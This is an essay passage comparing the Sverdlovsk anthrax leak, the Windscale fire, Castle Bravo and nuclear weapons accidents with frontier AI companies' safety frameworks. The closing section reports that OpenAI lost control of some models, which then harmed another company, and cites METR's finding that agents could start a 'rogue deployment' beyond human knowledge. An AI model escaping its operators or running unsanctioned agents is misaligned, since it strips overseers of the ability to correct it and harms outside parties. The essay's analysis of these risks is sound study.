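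Military officials continued to deny that the plant had released the anthrax. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that a single military release would have killed everyone in two or three days. He said his computer analysis favoured sabotage intended to discredit the institute. But the government's compensation list included five people who had lived in Compound 19. Among the victims Meselson's team studied, the most common delay before a fatal illness began was nine or ten days, and the longest was 43.

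### The price of concealment

Common antibiotics can cure anthrax if treatment starts very early. According to the team's case list, at least 27 of the people who died fell ill on 12 April or later, so a warning on the day of the release would have given doctors ten days or more to reach them. The plant's staff knew the wind direction at the time of the release, or could have found it out from the airport, and about 7,000 people lived in the affected area between the army base and the ceramics factory. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, but not to neighbours and colleagues who had breathed the same air.

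A warning would probably have saved some people, perhaps a dozen or more, but it would not have saved everyone. Spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, but the usual estimate of the incubation period was only two to six days, so doctors might have stopped the antibiotics too soon.

Once they had a diagnosis, the authorities brought suspected cases together in one hospital and, from mid-April, offered vaccination to 59,000 people, about 80 per cent of whom had at least one dose. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings. This makes little sense as a precaution against bad meat, so someone directing the work may have known or guessed that the spores had come through the air. But the public warnings were about meat, so a factory worker with a cough who had not bought meat from a private seller had no particular reason to hurry to a doctor.

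Concealment also made it harder to learn from the accident. This was the largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax in people, but doctors elsewhere had to wait until the 1990s for reliable evidence on how long the disease could take to appear. Managers of other plants in the programme, which also had filters and shifts, needed to know what had gone wrong. Even Alibek, who became the second most senior official in Biopreparat, seems to have learned about the filter from talking with colleagues rather than from a safety report.

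Alibek also argued that the programme would have ended by the mid-1980s if the United States had pressed as hard in 1979 as it did in 1990. That is very uncertain, since by 1990 the Soviet government was far weaker and more anxious for good relations. But the meat story helped divide the American experts who might have argued for more pressure.

### Why the plant was in a city

In the late 1940s the Ministry of Defence took over an infantry school in Sverdlovsk and rebuilt it as a biological plant, officially an institute of military hygiene. The site, known as Compound 19, had apartment buildings for about 5,000 people, and the army base next door had homes for 10,000 more. A crowded neighbourhood of small houses lay beyond the base.

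The Soviet government housed people inside the compound, probably including many specialists it could not easily replace, which suggests that it thought a serious leak unlikely. Indifference to the city's residents could explain the plant's location, but not the decision to put these specialists at risk. Convenience and secrecy must have mattered too, because the site already had buildings and foreigners could not normally enter the city. The failure to reconsider the location is more telling than the original choice, because nobody had much experience of making anthrax on a large scale in 1949, but by 1979 the army had been working there for thirty years.

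Officials also apparently did not offer the plant's neighbours anthrax vaccine before the accident. They could have done so and given farm disease as the reason, as they did afterwards. Soviet doctors told Meselson that the country inoculated nearly two million people a year against anthrax, including private owners of livestock around Sverdlovsk. Nobody knew how well the vaccine worked in people, but offering it would have cost little.

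The leadership therefore probably misjudged the risk. Even without foreseeing this particular mix-up, it could have expected a mistake eventually, because filters clog and workers have to change them. According to Bionity's article, these filters were the only barrier between the spores and the air outside. The same article describes an earlier leak at the army's institute in Kirov, which contaminated the city's sewers in 1953. If that is true, the ministry already had a warning about working with anthrax in a city.

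Competition explains why the plant was still making anthrax ten years after Nixon renounced biological weapons. Alibek said it produced the material continuously, and the KGB was still telling weapons scientists that the Americans were doing the same. But there is no evidence that anyone skipped the filter because of pressure to catch up, and the same mistake could have happened in any factory that works in shifts.

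Nobody at the plant is known to have been punished. The only people known to have been sentenced over the outbreak were the two meat sellers, who may well have broken veterinary rules but had not caused the deaths from inhaled spores. Punishing the technician or the supervisor would have done little for safety, because someone more senior had approved a plant that could run without its filter. Investigators in an open inquiry might have asked why.

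### One lapse in thirty years

A defender of the plant could reply that it had worked with dangerous material for three decades and had one serious accident. This defence has some merit, because even a plant with a 1 per cent chance of a release each year would have about a one in four chance of at least one release in thirty years.

Outsiders don't know whether this was the only such accident. It became known because the wind carried the spores over a crowded district. Soviet doctors counted 156 outbreaks of anthrax among animals in the region between 1949 and 1978. Most or all were probably natural, but a small release over farmland would have looked like another natural outbreak. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since 1975, and describes several others as nearly certain.

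Even one leak a century would be a poor record for a plant in a large city. The spores drifted south and left the city after four kilometres. If they had gone north, they would have passed over many more people. Alibek thought that tens or even hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the centre, but that is almost certainly too high for a release of this size. At the ceramics factory, 1 to 2 per cent of the daytime workers fell ill. The same rate across the entire city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and the cloud was much too narrow to cover it all.

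### The move to Stepnogorsk

Soon after the accident, the government closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan. Yeltsin said he had believed the facilities were gone for good and found out later that the laboratories had moved to another region.

The move shows that Soviet leaders had recognised a danger in making anthrax in a large city, but not whether they worried more about infecting people or about people noticing an accident, since a remote town reduced both risks. As after Berlin's death from plague, they continued the work elsewhere. Distance would protect the public from some leaks, but it would not stop a new shift from starting machines without a filter. The accident did not persuade Soviet leaders to slow down either. Wampler and Blanton report that Stepnogorsk went on to produce a more lethal form of anthrax than Sverdlovsk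 had.

American scientists and officials saw Stepnogorsk in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. Russia had let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk, but according to PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, it had never allowed Western inspectors into the plant there.

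## Nuclear weapons: the Windscale fire and the Castle Bravo test

The British and American governments also hid information about their nuclear accidents, but both eventually released the kind of forecasts and inquiry reports that outsiders have never seen for Sverdlovsk. Historians can therefore compare what officials expected with what happened in the October 1957 fire at Windscale, a British plutonium works, and in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954.

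### What Britain asked of its reactors

The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. Engineers called them piles because each was a stack of graphite blocks, with channels for cartridges of uranium fuel. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air then went up a tall chimney. The designers had considered water cooling, which the Americans used, but a water-cooled pile could run out of control if it lost its water, and Britain had few sites remote enough for one. Air cooling avoided that danger, but it would also supply any fire with oxygen and carry the smoke up the chimney into the atmosphere.

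The programme was rushed from the start. In 1950, while staff were preparing the first pile, managers decided to improve its performance by trimming metal from the fins on the fuel cartridges. According to Lowry (2017), the schedule left no time to send the cartridges back to the factory. Arnold writes in *Windscale 1957* (1992), the standard history of the accident, that they were "dealt with on the spot".

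In 1954 the Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well, and ministers wanted to test one before an international ban could stop them. The piles now had to make tritium, a form of hydrogen, alongside plutonium. Staff loaded them with new kinds of cartridge, some of which burned more easily than uranium, and tried to increase the output of reactors that had not been designed for this work.

The British government was afraid of getting a thermonuclear bomb too late, and it wanted one partly to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. Britain could not be first, since the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, but the effect on the people running the piles was much the same as in a race against an enemy.

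The staff at Windscale had several warnings of trouble. Graphite bombarded by neutrons stores energy, which it can later release suddenly as heat. The staff learned this in 1952, when a pile unexpectedly grew hotter after they had shut it down. They then began heating the graphite from time to time to release the energy, but some pockets did not respond, and operators sometimes had to heat the core twice. The piles had too few thermometers, and engineers had placed them where the core was hottest in normal running, not where it was hottest during these releases. The operators had no proper manual for the procedure. Managers nonetheless decided in 1957 to leave longer between releases, which let more energy build up.

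In the mid-1950s, surveyors also found radioactive particles of leaked fuel on the land around the site. The particles came from cartridges that went astray when staff pushed them out of the core, and then lay in the stream of hot air.

Pile No. 1 had gone through eight energy releases without a fire, which probably reassured everyone. But these successes were an increasingly poor guide to the next attempt, because the graphite was older each time, the cartridges had changed and the intervals between releases had grown longer.

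### The fire and the filters

Operators began the ninth release on 7 October 1957. The next morning they thought the core was cooling too soon, so they heated it again. By 10 October the instruments showed high temperatures and radioactivity in the chimney. Staff opened a channel and saw the cartridges inside glowing red.

Tom Tuohy, Windscale's deputy general manager, climbed to the top of the reactor several times that night to look at the flames. His colleagues used steel rods to push fuel out of the channels around the fire and make a firebreak. They tried carbon dioxide, which didn't work. On the morning of 11 October they pumped in water, although water on burning metal can produce explosive hydrogen. The fire died down only after Tuohy had the cooling air shut off.

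Nobody had planned for any of this. Sir Alan Cottrell compared the accident to a wartime battle, with its "misjudgements, professional rivalries, brilliant improvisation, desperate decisions", in his foreword to Arnold's history (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International).

The Windscale fire released about 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine, according to Ragheb, considerably more than Three Mile Island did in 1979. A reassessment fifty years later more than doubled the figure. Iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Nobody had set an emergency limit for iodine in milk, so scientists had to work one out while the contamination was spreading. The authorities then banned milk for about six weeks from an area that grew to 500 square kilometres.

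Ragheb cites an official estimate of about 30 additional cancer deaths, and other estimates run to about 100. These figures were calculated, not counted from patients. Devanney, a pro-nuclear commentator, points to a 2016 study of thyroid cancer by McNally and colleagues. The study found a slight excess among people in Cumbria who had been under 20 at the time of the fire, but much the same excess among those born between 1959 and 1963, after the iodine had decayed. The fire may still have killed people, since a study of this kind could easily miss a few dozen deaths.

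The release would have been worse without the chimney filters demanded by John Cockcroft, the physicist who ran Britain's nuclear research establishment. He insisted on them when construction was already well under way, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sixty-two years on*, and the builders had to put them at the top, about 125 metres up. The office of Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the piles, called the filters "follies".

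Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* says Windscale's filters trapped roughly 90 per cent of the escaping radioactive material. Ragheb writes that they trapped half of the strontium and caesium particles and had little effect on iodine. The 90 per cent figure can hardly apply to the whole release, because the filters could not hold back gases. Even by the lower figure, they kept a good deal of long-lived contamination off the farms.

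Cockcroft had recognised a risk that other senior people laughed at. By most accounts he was partly lucky, because he was alarmed by a report of particles near an American reactor, and they turned out to come from another part of the site. But he also had the rank to make the builders change a rushed project, which a junior engineer with the same worry might not have managed.

### Macmillan and the inquiry

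Sir William Penney, who led the design of Britain's bombs, headed a closed inquiry and reported within about two weeks. His committee thought the second heating had most probably burst a uranium cartridge, but it could not rule out that the fire had started in one of the cartridges staff had added for the hydrogen bomb. If it had, the deadline led directly to the fire. If not, the deadline still contributed by keeping an overstretched staff working a reactor with poor instruments. In either case, the managers misjudged the danger, because most of the warnings had come from their own site.

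The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that the Windscale accident would help Americans who still opposed nuclear cooperation with Britain, according to *No stranger to fall-out*, a Times Higher Education interview with Arnold. An American law of 1946 had ended the two countries' wartime nuclear partnership, as Brown describes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, and Macmillan was close to renewing that partnership.

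On 8 November Macmillan told the Commons that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), but he published a White Paper with a less technical version of Penney's findings. On the same day, Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, over the Pacific. The two governments signed their agreement in July 1958. Penney's full report stayed secret until 1988.

Unlike the cover story about infected meat at Sverdlovsk, the White Paper admitted that the instruments were inadequate and that the staff had made errors of judgement, which it traced to weaknesses in the organisation. The authorities had also told farmers why they could not sell their milk. By contrast, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym, in the Urals, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, the Soviet government did not officially acknowledge it until 1989, as IOP Publishing's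 *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* notes. Still, Macmillan kept the full Windscale findings from engineers outside the programme for thirty years, mainly to impress an ally.

Britain never restarted either pile. Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate soon afterwards, though Windscale's operator, the Atomic Energy Authority, did not need a licence from it. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, credits the fire with a lasting influence on safety culture, accident modelling and emergency planning.

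### Castle Bravo: the forecasts

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, in 1952, but no aircraft could carry it. Scientists then rushed to design usable bombs, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953 added to the pressure. The military task force running the American tests tried the first of the new designs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954.

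*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) is the official history of the test's fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, and for a Pentagon agency, and they generally defend the task force. The forecasts nevertheless compare badly with the results.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive yield | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons |
| Width of the cloud shedding dangerous fallout | 15 miles | About 100 miles |
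| Debris in the top of the cloud | Would fall too slowly to do harm | Much of it fell within hours |
| Inhabited atolls in danger | None | Rongelap, Rongerik, Utirik and Ailuk |

The yield was so high because the designers had wrongly discounted a reaction that took place in the device. Their forecast is usually quoted as four to eight megatons. But Kunkle and Ristvet found that the task force had also asked for an upper limit. In February the designers sent a figure high enough to cover the actual yield, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force used cautious limits of this kind to decide how far away to keep its aircraft, which may have saved their crews.

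The fallout forecast was the more serious mistake. After the Ivy Mike test, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. Many supposed that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and decay before coming down. Bravo's planners did not fully trust this theory, and they refused a proposal to use it as a reason to relax the rules on wind direction. They also doubled the predicted fallout area as a precaution. But they still assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a narrow column below the stratosphere. In July 1953 the scientist who had directed the aircraft sampling of Mike's cloud reported possible fallout from the top of the cloud, but the planners treated this as having no practical importance.

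The planners of the Bravo test inferred too much from one good result, the earlier Mike test. The task force had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike because nobody knew what would happen, but it evacuated no one before Bravo. Since 95 per cent of the debris from Mike had not been found, the planners should have realised that they did not understand where it went.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo's fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield of six megatons, because the cloud would still have been enormous. Later tests in the series largely support this. Koon, a land test with less than a hundredth of Bravo's yield, left more contamination on Rongelap than Union, a barge test of nearly seven megatons. The surface beneath the explosion evidently mattered a great deal, and the planners knew this, since they had developed barges partly to reduce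 fallout. They put Bravo on a reef because the scientists needed elaborate measurements. This does not show that Bravo would have done as much harm at the expected yield.

Some critics say that the commanders knew the wind was blowing towards Rongelap and fired anyway. At the midnight briefing, officers did discuss a pessimistic forecast in which low-altitude winds blew that way, but concluded that debris would take too long to arrive. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the dangerous material came from much higher up. They are probably right, given the size of the particles and the photographs of the cloud. But their evidence also shows that the planners left little margin for error, when a safe plan would have allowed for a normal forecasting error in either direction. The commanders reported afterwards that the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by about ten degrees,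 which was within the normal error but "unfortunately" in the wrong direction.

The equipment for Castle Bravo was ready by late February, when the winds were slightly better, but orders forbade a test before 1 March, so haste does not explain the choice of day.

### The islanders and the fishermen

White powder began to fall on Rongelap a few hours after the Bravo explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Someone who had stayed on Rongelap would eventually have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo, while the limit for task force staff was 3.9 roentgens.

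The task force had placed an automatic radiation monitor on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. The monitor could register at most 100 milliroentgens an hour, and the men had not been trained to interpret its readings. That afternoon the needle went off the scale. The commanders doubted the instrument because an aircraft they believed was nearby had found nothing, but the aircraft had flown somewhere else. In the evening the commanders asked for two more survey flights, but the messages sat in the flagship's radio room for about twelve hours.

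The servicemen received an order just after midnight to stay inside metal buildings. Louis Chrestensen, a radiation monitor who flew in the next morning, started evacuating them on his own initiative. Nobody told the people of Rongelap to wash and stay indoors until that evening, when the radiation in their village was 1,400 milliroentgens an hour. A ship collected them on 3 March, about two days after the explosion. The Navy's Pacific command had declined to keep any ships ready for an evacuation.

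Ailuk, with about 400 people, was further away. The commanders expected its inhabitants to receive several times the radiation limit for their own staff. They had two ships that could have taken everyone off, but they accepted the risk and left the islanders there without giving them a say. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that the commanders may have worried about deaths at sea during an evacuation, but they accept that one can argue the decision was wrong.

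Many of the Rongelap people suffered burns and lost hair, and most of those who were small children at the time later developed thyroid tumours. Within days of the evacuation, military doctors set up a study of the exposed islanders, and some people have suspected that the exposure was deliberate. The planning papers are evidence against this, because they list no medical experiments for the series. The only such proposal had involved mice, and the planners had dropped it a year earlier.

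The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 85 miles east of the explosion. It was some 25 miles outside the published danger area, whereas the civilian ships at Aralsk and off the Isle of Lewis had come closer than the military intended. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the area's boundaries existed mainly to keep spies away and had little to do with fallout, which a fisherman could hardly have known. Radar searches before the test missed the boat, and the task force learned of it from the newspapers two weeks later.

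Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died that September. American doctors attributed his death to infections from his many blood transfusions, while Japanese accounts attribute it to radiation. Both may have contributed, but he needed the transfusions only because ash from the test had fallen on him.

### A shift of the winds

On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that the people it had moved from the atolls had no burns and were all reported well. Many of the islanders had already been sick, though the claim about burns may have been true that day, because radiation burns take about two weeks to appear.

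Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, said on 31 March that the wind had "failed to follow the predictions". Nine days later the task force told the commission that the forecast had been nearly right. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that Strauss may have relied on an early report of a narrow band of fallout, so he was perhaps mistaken rather than lying. His explanation was still convenient, because it blamed bad luck. The cloud was several times wider than expected, which meant that the experts had not understood their own weapon. Strauss also told the president's press secretary that the *Lucky Dragon* was probably a "Red spy ship".

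The task force responded more sensibly than Strauss. It made the danger area much larger, kept the Rongelap people away for the rest of the series and cancelled two tests that it no longer needed. But fallout from the next test exposed their empty atoll to another 11 roentgens.

### The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the air

A mistake like the one about Bravo's yield could have been far worse in 1945. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb would start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

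The scientists calculated whether a burning region of air would gain energy from the reaction faster than it lost energy as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the fire goes out. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report. They deliberately assumed that the reaction was easier to start than anyone believed, and still found that the losses were larger. The losses fell as low as about 1.6 times the gains only at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach.

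Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, insisted that the first test could not set the atmosphere on fire, though writers sometimes describe it as a gamble with a small chance of ending the world. The 1946 report was a little more cautious and ended by calling further work "highly desirable". At the test, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1979 two physicists at another American weapons laboratory settled the matter by calculating that even the oceans could ignite only if they contained about twenty times more heavy hydrogen than they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

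The scientists who studied the air recognised a possible danger, checked it and judged it correctly during the war, while they still believed they were racing Germany. Bravo's designers also relied on a calculation to rule out a reaction, but they assumed that the reaction would contribute little. Teller's group made worst-case assumptions and checked whether they could still rule out a reaction in the air.

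### Weapons accidents without a nuclear explosion

The other good evidence for control is that there has never been an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, despite many accidents and close calls (Weaver, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*). The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Bombers crashed with bombs on board, and in 1980 a missile blew up in its silo in Arkansas and threw its warhead clear. Weaver's title refers to a 1968 American design standard, under which a weapon in an accident should have less than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion.

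In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the reassuring interpretation of this record. He searched formerly classified archives and found many more close calls than the public knew of, including a good number during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One night that October, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them.

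Sagan argued that luck played a large part in avoiding disaster, and that the armed forces learned less from near misses than they should have, because admitting them was embarrassing. He also described a conflict in managing nuclear weapons, which must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help with one goal can harm the other. Milan discusses this conflict in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies the same reasoning to systems that keep weapons ready for rapid launch.

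The absence of a nuclear explosion in the 32 accidents does not settle how likely one was. If each accident had carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the United States would have had a slightly better than even chance of avoiding one in all 32. At 10 per cent, its chance would have been only about 3 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it contains far too few accidents to confirm a risk of one in a million. Confidence in that figure has to come from the testing, modelling and analysis that Weaver describes.

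Safety design deserves much of the credit. In several early accidents, the crew was carrying the bomb without its nuclear core, so it could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The hardest case is Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a bomber broke up in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards exploding, and a single switch stopped it. The switch was there for that purpose, but an engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 thought one switch was far too little, and switches of the same kind had failed on other occasions. Podvig (2014), writing about fires and explosions on Soviet submarines, credits "a combination of sturdy design and some luck", which seems about right for the American record too.

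Other kinds of containment did fail. When bombers crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Air Force had accepted the risk of a crash and kept armed bombers in the air because it feared a surprise Soviet attack. It stopped the flights after Thule, but replacing older weapons took much longer. In the 1980s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety devices, were still pressing the armed forces to modify or retire some of these weapons.

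Better switches do not prevent false warnings, which worried Sagan at least as much as accidental explosions. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review of a history of American weapons accidents, describes weapons, command systems and war plans so closely linked that solving one problem created others.

Podvig points out that the accidents have not stopped. In December 2011 a fire broke out on the *Yekaterinburg*, a Russian missile submarine, while in dock near Murmansk. Officials said no nuclear weapons were on board, but a Russian magazine reported two months later that the submarine had still been carrying its missiles.

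## Frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies have existed for much less time than the big weapons programmes did, but outsiders know more about what their leaders believe. The leaders often discuss the dangers of their products in public, and the companies publish rules for handling those dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a detailed account of how it had lost control of some of its models in July. Its main American rivals are Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models.

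### Leaders who say they would rather go slower

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo. None of the leading companies paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

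At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer it. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and replied, "I think so." Both men said they could not slow down alone, and Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement.

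In June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

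The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone loses. A company that stops may lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals, while the danger from the rivals' models remains.

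Leaders who believe this and carry on are accepting a risk rather than misjudging it. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

But talk of slowing down is weak evidence of what a leader believes. An executive who asks for a worldwide pause, and expects not to get one, gives up very little. The request may even help the company by making the danger look like the government's responsibility. The warnings may also do the company some harm, however. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies' actions when slowing down would cost them money are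 better evidence.

### Whether the United States is racing China

American officials often describe AI as a contest with China, but they disagree about what winning would mean. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In June 2026 his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

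Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, measured success by market share, which would favour selling American products around the world, including to China. Amodei disagreed, saying in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In Davos he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

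The president's clearest act of racing came on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else. The order might have done little for safety, but by his own account he dropped it because of a rival, so his government was racing in that decision at least.

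Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing too. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying for policies meant to beat China comes from technology companies, which may gain from them. They add that even the American government has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on advanced chip exports.

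The opposing case rests partly on how quickly Chinese companies are catching up. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing their lead to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, because Chinese companies can compete fiercely for customers without their government seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence. A state pursuing a decisive secret advantage would be unlikely to give its models away, though doing so might help a country that is behind to weaken the leader's business.

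Chinese regulation is also ambiguous evidence. The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026) reports that China's rule-making on AI is accelerating significantly, while the United States has no comprehensive law. But a government can regulate the AI that its citizens use and still hurry to build something more powerful. Outsiders know mainly what China says and does in public, which might look the same whether or not it had a secret programme. Soviet officials expanded their biological weapons programme to compete with the United States, which had ended its own, and American analysts missed the expansion. Confident claims about Chinese or American intentions therefore deserve some suspicion.

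In September 2026 Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI safety. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the first meeting by November. The talks make it harder to argue that China would never discuss limits, but two governments can discuss safety while racing, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did. Rendall and colleagues worry more that China may start racing because it hears so often that the Americans already are.

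The companies have less reason to be unsure about their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic can see each other's products, prices and test results, and each would have a serious rival even if China had no AI industry.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what protection it will require before going further. The company is meant to decide this before it has an impressive new model to sell. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

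OpenAI called its highest risk level "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development of any model that reached this level while it worked out better protection.

By the spring of 2025, all three companies had written an exception for the behaviour of rivals.

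| Company | When it might require less protection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes, or is about to pass, the same danger level without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Other companies do not adopt similar measures |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with the most detailed conditions of any company. It said that before changing its requirements, it would confirm that the danger had actually changed, publicly acknowledge that it was changing them, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind argued that some protections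 do much less good if only one company adopts them.

This argument works fairly well for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, refusing it through another model prevents little harm. The argument works badly for accidents, because a careless rival does not make a company's own models safer. Suppose one company has a 10 per cent chance of a serious escape in a year and a more careful one has a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 14.5 per cent. If the careful company relaxes its rules until it is as risky as its rival, that chance rises to 19 per cent.

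The clauses also require a company to judge its rivals fairly. Its staff cannot fully inspect a rival's safeguards and have a commercial reason to conclude that they are poor.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the world could become less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace. Its call for a worldwide pause four months later followed the same logic.

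Anthropic had a point about the effects of stopping alone, but it already knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic kept the promise until it became inconvenient, which gave governments and customers a reason to rely on a commitment that was weaker than it looked. Withdrawing the promise openly was still better than leaving it in place and ignoring it.

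When Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it gave more attention to the possibility that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it, change it or shut it down. Earlier frameworks had concentrated more on what people might do with a model.

Some critics object to companies making these decisions at all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), which is mainly about military uses of AI, argues that the industry uses a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a danger, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about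 100 deaths a year per million people. Even during the real arms race of the Cold War, Starr asked what risks the public would accept.

The AI companies' frameworks contain no comparable limit on deaths. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, and company officials then judge whether the protection is good enough. The companies can reply that nobody has enough experience to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe as engineers might for a reactor, and that governments had not set a standard for them to follow. Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies letting a company that profits from releasing a model make the final decision on whether the model is safe enough.

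Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss the more extreme dangers as speculative. By the summer of 2026, an AI company had lost control of its models long enough for them to harm another company.

### The warnings before July 2026

In early 2026, the research organisation METR examined the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) that companies used internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models.

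METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they could not yet make one very hard to stop, but expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

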